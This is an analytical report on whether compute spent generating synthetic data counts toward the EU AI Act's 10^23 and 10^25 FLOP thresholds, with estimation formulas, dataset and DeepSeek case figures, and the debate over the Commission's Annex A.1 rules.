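# Counting the compute used to generate synthetic data toward the EU AI Act's training compute thresholds

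## What do the EU thresholds count as training compute?

The European Union's AI Act, in force since 1 August 2024, places duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, which can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks, as the models behind chatbots do. How heavy those duties are depends largely on a model's training compute, the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) that go into making it. Each operation is a single arithmetic step, such as an addition or a multiplication. A model that can generate language, or make images or video from text, normally counts as general-purpose once its training compute passes 10^23 FLOP. Above 10^25 FLOP, the Act presumes that the model poses systemic risk, which puts it in the most regulated class.

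The two EU thresholds differ in how they treat the compute used to generate synthetic data, meaning data produced by an AI model. Developers often train models partly on synthetic data, which takes compute for both the generator model that writes the data and the model trained on it. These may be the same model. A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and is trained on text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words). In a forward pass, the model runs once on its input and produces an output. During training, a backward pass follows, in which software works out how each parameter affected the error. The software then adjusts the parameters slightly. Generating text takes only forward passes.

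### Why a law counts arithmetic

Compute is attractive as a measure because a company can know the figure before anyone has seen what the model can do. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), an external study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, gives four reasons for using it. Models trained with more compute have tended to be more capable, a pattern researchers call scaling laws. Developers can estimate the figure before training and know it before release. Outsiders can check it, and companies that rent out chips could perhaps do so without seeing trade secrets. Compute also costs money, so a threshold set in FLOP applies to the developers with the most resources. An earlier paper with the same main title, *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), adds that developers who evade a threshold by training with less compute generally get a weaker model.

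Compute is not a measure of danger, and the Commission calls it an "imperfect proxy". Erben and colleagues think the link between capability and pre-training, the long first run over bulk text, has weakened. They list synthetic data among the causes, along with models that use more compute while answering.

### What each threshold triggers

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set the 10^23 FLOP figure as an indicative test for whether a model is general-purpose, a term the Act defines only in words. The test has exceptions in both directions. A model that took 10^24 FLOP to train but can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose, while a model trained with less than 10^23 FLOP is general-purpose if it turns out to be broadly competent.

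The provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation for the AI Office, the Commission body that implements these rules, and give information to companies that build the model into their own products. It must also have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the training content. Providers outside the EU must appoint a representative there. Providers of open-source models can be exempt from the documentation duties and the need for a representative, but not from the copyright policy or the summary.

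A provider whose model meets the 10^25 FLOP threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting it, or of learning that the model will meet it. The provider must also evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack. The open-source exemptions no longer apply. A model that meets the threshold is presumed to pose systemic risk, but the provider may contest this, and the Commission may also designate models below the threshold. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. Fines can reach 3% of global annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027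 to comply.

### From Article 51(2) to Annex A.1

The binding rule is Article 51(2), which applies the presumption to a model when the "cumulative amount of computation used for its training" is greater than 10^25 FLOP. It does not list what counts toward that amount.

Recital 111 partly explains what counts. Recitals are the numbered explanations at the head of an EU law. Courts use them to interpret the articles, but a recital cannot create a duty by itself. In Recital 111, the legislators wrote that the cumulative amount of compute covers activities and methods intended to enhance the model's capabilities before deployment, "such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning". Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, more selective set of data. The legislators therefore stated the principle of counting generation compute before the Commission did.

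The Commission set out the detailed rules for counting synthetic data in Annex A.1 of its July 2025 guidelines, under the heading "What should be estimated?". The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission has sole power to enforce the duties that the thresholds trigger, and it repeats in its questions and answers that it will base its enforcement on the guidelines. A provider who disagrees with Annex A.1 is free to ignore it and argue the point in court. That provider would be arguing against the legislators' own words in recital 111 if it claimed that synthetic data doesn't count at all, but the rules on discarded samples and on the line between public and private data come only from the Commission.

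Sources conflict on which edition of the guidelines is current. The page for the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) gives 18 July 2025 as the publication date, and in late August 2026 the Commission still listed the same documents on the Swedish version of that page. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law-firm note of 30 July 2026, dates guidelines on general-purpose AI to 18 July 2026 and, further down, to 28 April 2026. By far the most likely explanation for the July date is a slip for 2025, since the day and month are the same and the note's description (the 10^23 figure, the open-source exemptions, the deadlines of August 2026 and August 2027) matches the 2025 text. The April date remains unexplained.

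We found no sign of a change to Annex A.1. The European Commission's FAQ gave the same rule on synthetic data as of April 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a regulation amending the Act, became applicable on 27 July 2026, but Mayer Brown's summary of it includes no amendment to Article 51. The Commission can raise or lower the 10^25 threshold by a delegated act, without new legislation.

### What goes into the cumulative total

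Annex A.1 begins with two definitions of "training compute". For a model without systemic risk, it means the compute "directly contributing to parameter updates in the model". For a model with systemic risk, and for deciding whether a model has systemic risk, it means cumulative training compute. This definition is broader, and as a general rule providers should count "all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities".

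The European Commission applies that rule to synthetic data. If the data is not publicly accessible, the provider counts the compute from the forward passes that generated it, including any data later discarded, in addition to the compute used to train on it. In the Commission's example, a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10. The compute used to generate all 100 counts, because the developer needed all of them to select the best 10.

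A number of things stay out of the cumulative total:

- Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible. The Commission's reason is practical: such data may be impossible to tell apart from everything else on the internet.
- Training the parent model in distillation, the technique of teaching a new model from the outputs of an existing one.
- Training auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score a model's answers during training.
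- Evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), so long as they are purely diagnostic.
- Research that improves the model only through what people learn from it. Experiments in synthetic data generation that fail, and whose results the developer discards, belong here.
- Repeating calculations to save memory.

The Commission presents these as examples and says the list may change.

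Suppose a company spends 8 × 10^24 FLOP training a model and another 3 × 10^24 FLOP generating private data for it. The company rejects nine-tenths of that data, and the generator model itself took 4 × 10^25 FLOP to train. The cumulative total includes the compute spent on rejected samples but not the generator's training, so it is 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, which is over the threshold. With publicly accessible data of the same size and quality, the total would be 8 × 10^24 FLOP and the presumption would not apply, although the model would be just as capable.

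Whether a parent model's training compute counts toward the total depends on what the developer takes from the model. If the developer merges the weights (the trained parameters) of existing models, or starts training from such weights, it counts the compute used to train those models. If it takes only the parent's outputs, it counts the compute used to generate them but not the compute used to train the parent.

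Some cases are less clear. Rejected samples count and failed experiments do not, but Annex A.1 has no test for a batch of data that mostly failed and yielded a few usable examples. By the reasoning that counts rejected samples, the whole batch should count once the developer trains on any of it. It is also unclear by when data must be public for its generation compute to be excluded, and whether publishing it after training would be enough. Training a reward model is on the list of exclusions, but running one to pick the best 10 samples out of 100 is not. That compute would seem to count under the general rule, since the selection makes the data good.

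### Why the 10^23 test is narrower

The natural reading of Annex A.1 excludes generation compute from the 10^23 test. A forward pass that generates a training example does not change the parameters of the model that will learn from it until that model trains on the example. The word "directly" would add little if generation counted too.

The rest of the guidelines supports this. The Commission writes "training compute" in section 2.1, which sets the 10^23 criterion, and "cumulative training compute" in section 2.3.1, on systemic risk. The passages on synthetic data and exclusions, like recital 111, concern only the cumulative total. The cross-references in sections 2.1 and 2.3.1 point three paragraphs too early, so headings are more reliable than paragraph numbers.

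The Commission derived the 10^23 FLOP threshold from eight unnamed models listed in Annex A.3, seven language models and one image generator. Each has roughly a billion parameters and took between 7.5 × 10^22 and 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP to train. These figures cover only the training run and exclude any compute that another model may have used to generate training data. Including generation compute in a new model's total would therefore mean comparing that total with a threshold based on figures that exclude it.

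The Commission has not been careful about this elsewhere. In the same April 2026 list of questions, it described a general-purpose model as one trained with more than 10^23 FLOP "of cumulative compute". WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) also calls the measure behind the 10^23 test cumulative, though it wrongly defines FLOP as operations per second, which is a measure of speed. The Commission's phrase comes in an answer about when providers should make their estimates, where it mentions both thresholds together, and it is weak evidence against the Commission's deliberate definition. Still, a provider whose model falls under 10^23 FLOP only because the estimate excludes the compute used to generate synthetic data would do well to ask the AI Office first.

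### Estimating the number

Providers may use any method of estimation, and the guidelines describe two. The architecture-based one works from the model's size and data. For large language models of the ordinary dense kind, in which every parameter takes part in processing every token,

C ≈ 6 × P × D,

where C is the compute in FLOP, P the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The six is roughly two operations per parameter for each token in the forward pass and four in the backward pass. One of the models in Annex A.3 has 3.8 billion parameters and trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, which gives 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. In designs that use only some of their parameters for a given token, the usual practice is to put those active parameters in place of P.

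The hardware-based method works from the machines:

C = N × L × H × U,

where N is the number of chips, L the time they ran in seconds, H their peak speed in FLOP per second, and U the share of that peak they actually reached. Another Annex A.3 model took 370,000 chip-hours on chips with a peak of 989 trillion FLOP per second. At an assumed utilisation of 50%, that comes to about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. Low-precision arithmetic, which is cheaper, counts the same as any other.

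The estimate must be accurate, in the provider's best judgement, to within 30% of the reported figure, and the provider must document its assumptions. A provider that reports 8 × 10^24 FLOP in good faith may therefore have used anywhere from 5.6 × 10^24 to 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP, and the top of that range is over the 10^25 threshold.

Providers should make the estimate before the main pre-training run starts, so they have to forecast the generation compute as well. If the forecast is under 10^25 FLOP, they must keep tracking the total, even after release, because the European Commission treats everything the same provider later does to a model as part of the same model. A provider could therefore exceed the threshold months after release by generating data for an update. This is slightly at odds with recital 111, where the legislators wrote of enhancing capabilities "prior to deployment".

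Rollouts are the hardest case. They are the many attempts a model makes at a task during reinforcement learning. A program or another model scores the attempts, and training pushes the model towards whatever scored well. The annex never uses the word "rollout", but this hardly matters at 10^25 FLOP. The general rule covers rollouts because they contribute to the model's capabilities, and the passage on synthetic data usually covers them too, as private data that a model generated.

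Whether generating rollouts counts as training compute could matter at the 10^23 FLOP threshold. One can argue that generating a rollout contributes directly to a parameter update, since the software computes the update from that rollout, often within the same loop. One can also argue that the forward passes that generate a rollout don't change the model themselves, like those that generate any other synthetic example. The estimation methods don't settle the question because they treat generation differently. The formula 6 × P × D excludes the compute used to generate rollouts, whether or not the developer trains on them. A chip-hour count on a cluster that alternates between generating rollouts and training on them includes both, unless the provider separates the two. The Commission also gives a more general architecture formula, which multiplies the number of forward passes "made during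 training" by the compute for a full forward and backward pass. Applied literally, it would count about three times the compute actually used to generate each rollout. A provider with a small model near 10^23 FLOP and a long reinforcement learning run could defend a figure above or below the threshold.

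## How much compute does generating synthetic data take?

Generating synthetic data can take less than 1% of the compute of the training run that uses it, or several times as much as that run. The amount depends mainly on how large the generator is relative to the model that trains on its output, and on how much of that output the developer discards.

### The ratio of generation to training

Training a model with P active parameters on D tokens takes about 6 × P × D FLOP, a third of it for forward passes. Generation needs only those, so a generator with M active parameters that processes G tokens uses about 2 × M × G. G covers the prompts and source documents that go into the generator as well as the text that comes out, including text the developer later discards. Dividing generation by training gives:

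generation ÷ training ≈ (M ÷ P) × (G ÷ D) ÷ 3

If the generator is the same size as the new model and G is 30% of D, generation adds 10% to the training run. Discarding samples raises this percentage quickly. If only 5% of the training tokens are synthetic but the developer keeps just one sample in ten, the generator processes half as many tokens as the training run does, and generation adds about 17%. If the developer kept only the top 1% of samples, a rate that Erben and colleagues mention in *Training Compute Thresholds*, generation would add 167%.

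Generating synthetic data tends to add the most compute, relative to training, for small models, because their generators are often much larger than they are. When a 70-billion-parameter model generates data for a 3-billion-parameter model, and the number of generated tokens is 40% of the number of training tokens, generation takes about 3.1 times as much compute as training.

The formula leaves out attention, the part of the calculation that relates each token to the ones before it, which takes more compute as the text gets longer. This hardly matters for most training data, but it can for long chains of reasoning. *What went into training DeepSeek-R1*, by the research institute Epoch AI, estimates that attention in the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 takes as much compute as the rest of the arithmetic once the text reaches about 5,000 tokens, so 2 × M × G would be about half the true figure.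 Meta's Llama 3 70B reaches the same point at about 50,000 tokens.

### What dataset builders have disclosed

The best figures come from open datasets. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) describes FinePhrase, a Hugging Face dataset made by having a small model rewrite web pages as tutorials, tables, maths problems and lists of questions and answers. It also compares the compute used to generate FinePhrase with that used for three other synthetic datasets. In the table below, the generators, token counts and Nvidia H100 chip-hours are disclosed, and the last two columns are inferred. The first of these is the compute, calculated as 2 × M × the tokens written, and the second is that compute divided by what the chips could have done at their peak of 989 trillion FLOP per second.

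| Dataset | Generator | Tokens written | H100 chip-hours | FLOP to write them (inferred) | Share of chips' peak (inferred) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmopedia | Mixtral 8x7B | 25 billion | over 10,000 | 6 × 10^20 | under 2% |
| SYNTH | fine-tuned models, taken here as 12 billion parameters | 80 billion | 4,000 | 1.9 × 10^21 | 13% |
| REWIRE | Llama 3.3 70B | 400 billion | about 352,000 | 5.6 × 10^22 | 4–5% |
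| FinePhrase | SmolLM2 1.7B | 486 billion | about 14,700 | 1.7 × 10^21 | 3% |

The inferred compute is a minimum because it leaves out the compute used to process the original documents. If those were about as long as the rewritten versions, the true figures would be about double. FinePhrase has more tokens than REWIRE but took about a thirtieth of the compute to generate, because its generator is about a fortieth of the size.

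All four are small compared with a large training run. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-V3's pre-training took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, based on 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens. Generating the whole REWIRE dataset would have added just under 2% to that. If 80% of DeepSeek-V3's training data had been synthetic, generating it with a model the size of FinePhrase's would have added only a little over 1%, excluding the compute for the source documents.

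In practice, DeepSeek used no compute to generate synthetic data for DeepSeek-V3, at least for pre-training. DeepSeek stated in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025) that the base model's data was plain web pages and e-books with no deliberate synthetic data, though some of the web pages contained answers from OpenAI's models.

Other developers do use synthetic data in bulk. According to Niklaus and colleagues, Microsoft's Phi-4, Alibaba's Qwen3 and recent Nvidia models each used hundreds of billions of synthetic tokens in pre-training. Nemotron-CC, an Nvidia dataset, involved rephrasing two trillion tokens. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 also relied on rephrasing, according to *It's All Training* (2026), a paper from the French company PleIAs. A token count alone gives only a range for the compute, which also depends on the size of the generator. Writing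 two trillion tokens takes 4 × 10^22 FLOP with a 10-billion-parameter generator and 2.8 × 10^23 with a 70-billion-parameter one, or about 1% to 9% of the compute for a training run like DeepSeek-V3's.

For small models, generating the data can take more compute than training. *It's All Training* introduces SYNTH, a dataset that PleIAs built from some 58,000 Wikipedia articles, and a 594-million-parameter model trained only on it. The model trained on roughly 157 billion tokens, about two passes over the dataset, which took around 5.6 × 10^20 FLOP. Generating SYNTH took more than three times as much compute if a 12-billion-parameter model wrote all of it. This is an inference, because PleIAs used a 12-billion-parameter model to write the questions and an 8-billion-parameter one for arithmetic, and the split between generators is unclear. PleIAs also gives a total of about 6,100 chip-hours,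 higher than the 4,000 in the table. However, the company trained several models on SYNTH, so counting all the compute used to generate it toward one model overstates the compute used to develop that model.

Developers apparently have little reason to use large generators for rephrasing. Niklaus and colleagues trained models on an equal mix of web text and rephrased text, and varied the generator from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. By the formula, generating the data for their 1.2-billion-parameter model took about 14% of the model's training compute with a 1-billion-parameter generator and about 375% with the 27-billion-parameter one. The larger generator gave slightly worse results, with an average benchmark score of 14.76 against 15.31. When the trained model had 6.2 billion parameters, the two generators gave nearly equal results. One exception was a complicated prompt that asks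 the generator to plan before rewriting, for which a 4-billion-parameter generator did better than the smaller ones.

This result may not apply to data whose value comes from the generator's own knowledge or reasoning. Rephrasing adds little to the source document, but the quality of a worked solution to a hard problem depends on the ability of the model that wrote it. Developers who want such solutions have good reason to use the strongest generator available to them and to discard wrong answers.

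### Why chip-hours overstate generation

Some developers report chip-hours instead of FLOP. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) is unusual in reporting generation's share directly. Its data pipeline, which uses a 1-billion-parameter generator, took 26.7% of all chip-hours for a 400-million-parameter model and 19.2% for a 1.1-billion-parameter model. The share falls as the model grows, which is what the formula predicts when the generator stays the same.

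These are shares of chip-hours, not FLOP, and an hour of generation usually involves far fewer operations than an hour of training. A model generates text one token at a time, and the chip has to fetch the parameters from memory at each step, so its arithmetic units are idle most of the time. Training processes long stretches of text at once, which keeps them busier. Erben and colleagues give 20% to 60% of peak as typical for training language models, whereas the calculated figures for generating the datasets in the table range from under 2% to 13%. If the data pipeline for the 400-million-parameter model ran at a quarter of the utilisation of pre-training, its 26.7% of chip-hours would be about 8% of the FLOP. The pipeline's hours also include training the generator by reinforcement learning, so not all of them were spent on generation.

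A provider who estimates generation compute from chip-hours should therefore measure utilisation separately for generation. At the 50% utilisation that the Commission assumed in its worked example for a training run, the estimate for FinePhrase would be 2.6 × 10^22 FLOP, about 16 times the figure in the table. The table's figure leaves out the compute the generator used to process the source documents, which explains some of that gap, but probably not most of it.

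### Judging can cost more than writing

Developers often use a second model to score synthetic samples and pick the best, which can take far more compute than generating the samples. *Human or Synthetic?* (2026) gives full token counts for two sets of synthetic preference data, which consist of pairs of answers labeled with which is better. An 8-billion-parameter model generated the answers and a 32-billion-parameter model judged them.

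For the helpfulness set, the generator read 273 million tokens and wrote 24 million, so counting only the text it wrote would have missed more than nine-tenths of the tokens it processed. The judge read 958 million tokens and wrote 1.3 billion, because it reasoned at length before each verdict. By the formula 2 × M × G, judging took about 31 times as much compute as generation for this set and about 87 times as much for the second set, on summarising. The totals were small, at around 1.5 × 10^20 and 3 × 10^20 FLOP, but similar ratios would matter at a larger scale.

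### Rollouts in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the generator is the model being trained, so M equals P. Generating a rollout token takes 2 × P FLOP, and training on it takes 6 × P. If the developer trains once on every rollout, generation therefore adds about 33% to the compute used for the updates. Training on only one rollout in four raises this to about 133%, while training three times on every rollout lowers it to about 11%.

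How many rollouts developers discard depends on the method. DeepSeek's method has the model attempt each question several times and scores each attempt against the group's average. Wrong answers are useful because they show the model what to avoid. But if every attempt gets the same score, none differs from the average and the model learns nothing from them. The compute used on very easy or impossible questions is therefore largely wasted, even though the developer doesn't discard those rollouts. DeepSeek also runs each rollout through a frozen earlier copy of the model to keep the new one from drifting too far. This adds a forward pass, which takes about a third as much compute as the update.

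Epoch AI estimated the compute used in the reinforcement learning behind DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the first stage of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek built on V3 and released in January 2025. It assumed 8,000 training steps, each with 1,024 questions, 64 attempts per question and 4,000 tokens per attempt, for about two trillion tokens. Epoch AI counted 4 FLOP per active parameter to generate each token, double the usual figure because V3's attention is compute-intensive, and another 4 for the backward pass. The total was 6.1 × 10^23 FLOP, about 20% of V3's pre-training compute, and generation made up half of that total. Epoch AI called the batch size the biggest source of uncertainty because it had taken the numbers of questions and attempts from earlier DeepSeek work.

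That estimate now looks much too high. DeepSeek later disclosed that R1-Zero took 198 hours on 512 H800 chips, or 101,000 chip-hours. Running at their 16-bit peak throughout, those chips could have performed about 3.6 × 10^23 operations. Even at the faster 8-bit speed that Epoch AI assumed for V3, they would have fallen short of the estimated 6.1 × 10^23. Epoch AI probably assumed too large a batch. It used 65,536 rollouts per step, but for a smaller model in the same paper, DeepSeek used 512 (32 questions with 16 attempts each). If R1-Zero used the same batch size as the smaller model, the estimate would fall to about 5 × 10^21 FLOP.

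An estimate from chip-hours supports the same conclusion. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, use utilisation figures of 1% to 20% for reinforcement learning. Applied to R1-Zero's chip-hours, these give between 4 × 10^21 and 7 × 10^22 FLOP, or roughly 0.1% to 2% of V3's pre-training compute. Erben and colleagues state that DeepSeek-R1 spent about 20% of its compute on post-training, but they cite Epoch AI's article for this, so that figure is probably far too high as well.

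DeepSeek also disclosed that creating the roughly 800,000 examples it used for fine-tuning took 5,000 chip-hours, out of 147,000 for all of R1's training on top of V3. Most of the examples were R1's own reasoning with the wrong answers filtered out. The 147,000 chip-hours were about 5.5% of the 2.66 million that Epoch AI calculated for V3's pre-training. But R1 is nearly two years old, and a developer that now runs reinforcement learning at a much larger scale would use correspondingly more compute for rollouts.

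AlphaGo Zero, an older DeepMind program that learned to play Go entirely by playing against itself, used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to generate each move and about 10^11 FLOP to train on it, according to Erben and colleagues. Generation therefore took about 540 times as much compute as training. Before each move, the program searched through many possible continuations and ran its neural network on the positions it reached, using roughly 1,600 forward passes for every position it trained on. The Act's thresholds would not apply to AlphaGo Zero because it could only play Go, but a language model that searched as widely before settling on each training example would have a similar ratio of generation to training compute.

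### What company spending can show

No frontier developer appears to publish what share of its compute it uses to generate synthetic data. Erben and colleagues noted in 2025 that DeepSeek was the only maker of reasoning models that had shared detailed information about its training methods or how it divided its compute. Denain and Wu wrote in March 2026 that companies rarely disclose how they divide their compute.

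Outsiders can instead compare estimates of a company's total spending on research and development compute with the cost of its final training runs. Denain and Wu, writing for Epoch AI, estimate that final runs made up 9.6% of the roughly $5 billion OpenAI spent on this compute in 2024. For two smaller Chinese companies that published accounts when they went public, the shares were 22.6% of $141 million at MiniMax and 12.3% of $216 million at Z.ai. The rest went to scaling experiments, basic research, unreleased models and synthetic data.

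The OpenAI figure is rough because Epoch AI based it on press reports of investor documents that included projections for the last quarter of the year. Epoch AI also had to make assumptions about how OpenAI spread its research costs over time. MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, and falls to about 12% without it.

The remainder sets an upper limit on what OpenAI could have spent generating synthetic data, at about nine times the cost of the final runs. Nobody thinks OpenAI spent all of it this way, but the figures don't separate data generation from failed experiments. They also cover the company's whole output for a year, so it isn't possible to tell from them how much data went into any one model. The upper limit has since risen in absolute terms. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* cited a projection of about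 $9 billion for OpenAI's research and development compute in 2025.

Shares of spending also don't translate directly into shares of FLOP. Denain and Wu point out that research tends to use chips less efficiently than a final run, because chips sit idle between experiments and some jobs fail, so a dollar of research buys fewer operations. The ceiling in FLOP is therefore probably lower than nine times the compute of the final runs. This ceiling doesn't apply to rollouts, because Denain and Wu count post-training as part of the final run. The 9.6% therefore includes what OpenAI spent on compute to generate rollouts for its released reasoning models.

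## Should the compute that generates synthetic data be counted?

Outside experts commissioned by the Commission's Joint Research Centre recommend leaving out most of the compute that generates synthetic data. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Alexander Erben, Max Negele, Lennart Heim and Jaime Sevilla would exclude the compute used to generate reusable synthetic data and to train the generator. They acknowledge that recital 111 supports counting synthetic data generation, which it lists. The Commission followed the recital and counts synthetic data generation, except when the data is publicly accessible.

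The dispute concerns only the cumulative compute total that is compared with the 10^25 threshold, and it is more about what makes a good measure than about what the law means. Erben and colleagues want a figure that different developers can calculate in the same way and that covers the compute spent on one particular model. The Commission's general rule is to include all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities.

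### A test with two questions

Erben and colleagues would count a computation if the answer to either of these questions is yes:

1. Does it directly update the final model's parameters?
2. Does it create inputs specific to this model, which depend on the model's current state?

Generating a reusable dataset such as FinePhrase, the collection of rewritten web pages, meets neither condition. It did not change the parameters of the models that later train on the dataset, and the generated text did not depend on the state of those models. By this test, a model's training compute includes the compute used to train on FinePhrase but not the compute used to generate it.

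The compute used to generate rollouts counts. Generating a rollout does not change the model's parameters, but each rollout is an attempt by the current version of the model, and a later version would have made a different one. Erben and colleagues reason the same way about AlphaGo Zero, arguing that the games it played against itself would be much less useful for training another program. They therefore agree with the Commission about rollouts.

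The test works less well for cases in between. Erben and colleagues apply it to Tülu 405B, an open model that the research institute AllenAI tuned to give answers people prefer. Several models, including the one about to be tuned, answer a set of prompts. A capable outside model grades the answers, and the developer trains on pairs of better and worse ones. The training also uses the probability that a frozen copy of the model assigns to each answer. Erben and colleagues count the compute for those probabilities, which are useless to any other model, but not the compute for the answers and grades, which other developers could reuse. They estimate that the tuning, including the frozen copy's forward passes, took about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, which is tiny compared with the 4 × 10^25 for the original training.

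But some of the excluded answers came from the same model that AllenAI was about to tune, so they depend on its state about as much as the probabilities do. The difference is whether anyone else could use them, which neither of the two questions covers. DeepSeek-R1's fine-tuning examples raise the same problem, because most of them depended on the state of the model that generated them, yet any other model could train on them.

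Erben and colleagues also give three grounds for excluding a computation from the count, but they don't make clear whether one is enough. Generating synthetic data meets two of them, since it doesn't directly update the parameters and a developer could do it at any time without affecting the training. It doesn't meet the other, that training never uses the computation's output, because the model is trained on the synthetic data.

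### The objections

The main reason Erben and colleagues give for excluding reusable data is that it keeps its value after the training run. Because a developer can store the data and train other models on it, Erben and colleagues see generating it as closer to building a dataset than to training a model. Suppose a company uses 2 × 10^24 FLOP to generate a private dataset and trains ten models on it. Annex A.1 has no rule for dividing that compute, and under the general rule all of it would count toward each model. The ten totals would then include 2 × 10^25 FLOP of generation compute, ten times what the company used. This is a distortion if the threshold is meant to track money, but not if it is meant to track capability, because each model gets the full benefit of the data. Trained weights can also be reused to build many models, and both the Commission and Erben and colleagues would still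 count the compute that went into those weights.

Discard rates also vary. One developer might generate 10 answers and keep the best, while another generates 100. If the two chosen answers are equally good, the second took ten times as much compute for the same training value. Erben and colleagues correctly conclude that there is no consistent relationship between compute and samples. But the Commission asks for total compute, not a figure per sample, and a developer who ran the generator can get the total from token counts or chip logs.

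The compute used to generate data is harder to estimate when the data is bought through an API. An API lets customers run a company's model over the internet without seeing the model itself. Erben and colleagues cite UltraFeedback, a preference dataset built using 17 models, many of them closed and with undisclosed compute. A buyer can count the tokens but can only guess at the generator's size. In most cases this uncertainty hardly matters. Suppose a provider buys 100 billion tokens from a model with between 30 and 300 billion active parameters. The formula 2 × M × G puts the compute used to generate them between 6 × 10^21 and 6 × 10^22 FLOP, at most 0.6% of the 10^25 threshold.

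Discarded data is a bigger problem for anyone who buys a finished dataset, because the buyer can't work out the discard rate from the data and has to rely on what the seller discloses. If the seller kept only 1% of what it generated, the range in the same example becomes 6 × 10^23 to 6 × 10^24 FLOP, and the top of that range is more than half the threshold.

Erben and colleagues also want the same treatment for companies that generate data in-house and companies that buy it. Annex A.1 already provides this formally, because it applies to any synthetic data that is not publicly accessible, whoever generated it, though a buyer has to guess more about the compute used. Equal treatment is also no reason to prefer exclusion, since counting the compute for both companies would treat them equally too. The disparity between synthetic and human-written data is larger. A company that pays mathematicians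 to write solutions adds nothing to its compute total, while a company that has a model write equally good ones adds the compute the model used.

An auditor can't reliably tell from a dataset which texts a model wrote, let alone which model wrote them, so the rule is hard to enforce against a dishonest provider. Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators compare a provider's compute estimate from chip use with its estimate from parameters and tokens. This works best for one large run on one cluster. But generating data means running a finished model, and Erben and colleagues note that companies can spread such work across many smaller sites. They also suggest investigating models that perform unusually well for their declared compute. This might expose undeclared synthetic data, but it would also flag a developer with unusually good human data. An honest provider that generated its own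 data knows what it ran, so it doesn't need to work this out from the dataset.

*Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, an industry submission from June 2025 in the German parliament's lobby register, asks the Commission to drop the requirement. It argues that a whole synthetic dataset is unlikely to end up in the final training mix, and that isolating the compute for the portions used is "technically infeasible". An exact figure may well be infeasible, but an estimate is simple. If a company generates a trillion tokens, trains on a random 300 billion and saves the rest for another model, 30% of the generation compute is a defensible estimate. If a filter picked out the best 300 billion and the company threw away the rest, all of the generation compute counts, so there is nothing to isolate. The submission also describes training compute as "readily trackable"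 and asks the Commission to accept robust estimation methods, which would work for synthetic data too.

### The case for counting

Recital 111 covers activities "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model", and developers generate training data for that purpose. The wording applies even if someone else could also use the data.

There is also a practical argument for counting it. According to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, pre-training made up 90–99% of training compute when legislators drafted the Act, and pre-training compute was a reasonable proxy for capability. Developers now rely heavily on distillation, synthetic data, reward models and reasoning training. These can use a lot of compute and make models more capable, but regulators often leave them out of the count.

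Synthetic data can improve a model. Erben and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which fine-tuning on synthetic maths problems raised a 1.3-billion-parameter model's score from 45% to 68% on GSM8K, a test of school-level maths. The extra compute was about 2% of that used in the original training. This makes the experiment weak evidence for counting the extra compute, since adding 2% to the total would barely reflect such a large gain.

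The other worry is that developers could use synthetic data to make a model more capable while keeping its counted compute low. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) examines this for distillation and other ways of reusing models. In one set of experiments it cites, the best distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60% less training compute. It also cites Orca, a 13-billion-parameter model that learned from GPT-4 and ChatGPT and took about a tenth as much compute as ChatGPT. Pistillo and Villalobos recommend that the EU and the United States take into account a reduction in compute of up to about tenfold when they apply compute thresholds to such models.

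The tenfold figure is less well supported than the 60% one. Training a student model with a tenth of its teacher's compute is a tenfold saving only if the student performs as well as the teacher, and comparing their compute alone doesn't show that it does. Pistillo and Villalobos also caution that their estimates come from experiments that weren't designed to measure savings.

It was once unclear how the Act treated distillation from a teacher below the threshold, but the Commission has since excluded the training of parent models, whatever their size. Suppose a developer spends 2 × 10^24 FLOP training a student and 3 × 10^23 generating private data for it with a teacher that took 4 × 10^25 FLOP to train. The student's total is 2.3 × 10^24. Adjusting for a tenfold compute saving from distillation would raise this to 2.3 × 10^25, well above the 10^25 threshold, but adjusting for a 60% saving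 would raise it to only 5.8 × 10^24. Counting the generation compute adds at most 15% to the student's total, so it does little to close the loophole created by excluding the teacher's training.

Counting all of the teacher's training compute would close the gap left by excluding it, but a model fine-tuned on a few thousand of the teacher's answers would then absurdly be assigned the teacher's whole 4 × 10^25 FLOP. Counting only part of it would require measuring how much the teacher's training improved the data, which Erben and colleagues consider exceptionally difficult. The Commission would therefore address the gap mostly through its power to designate models below the threshold.

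### Does generation compute predict capability?

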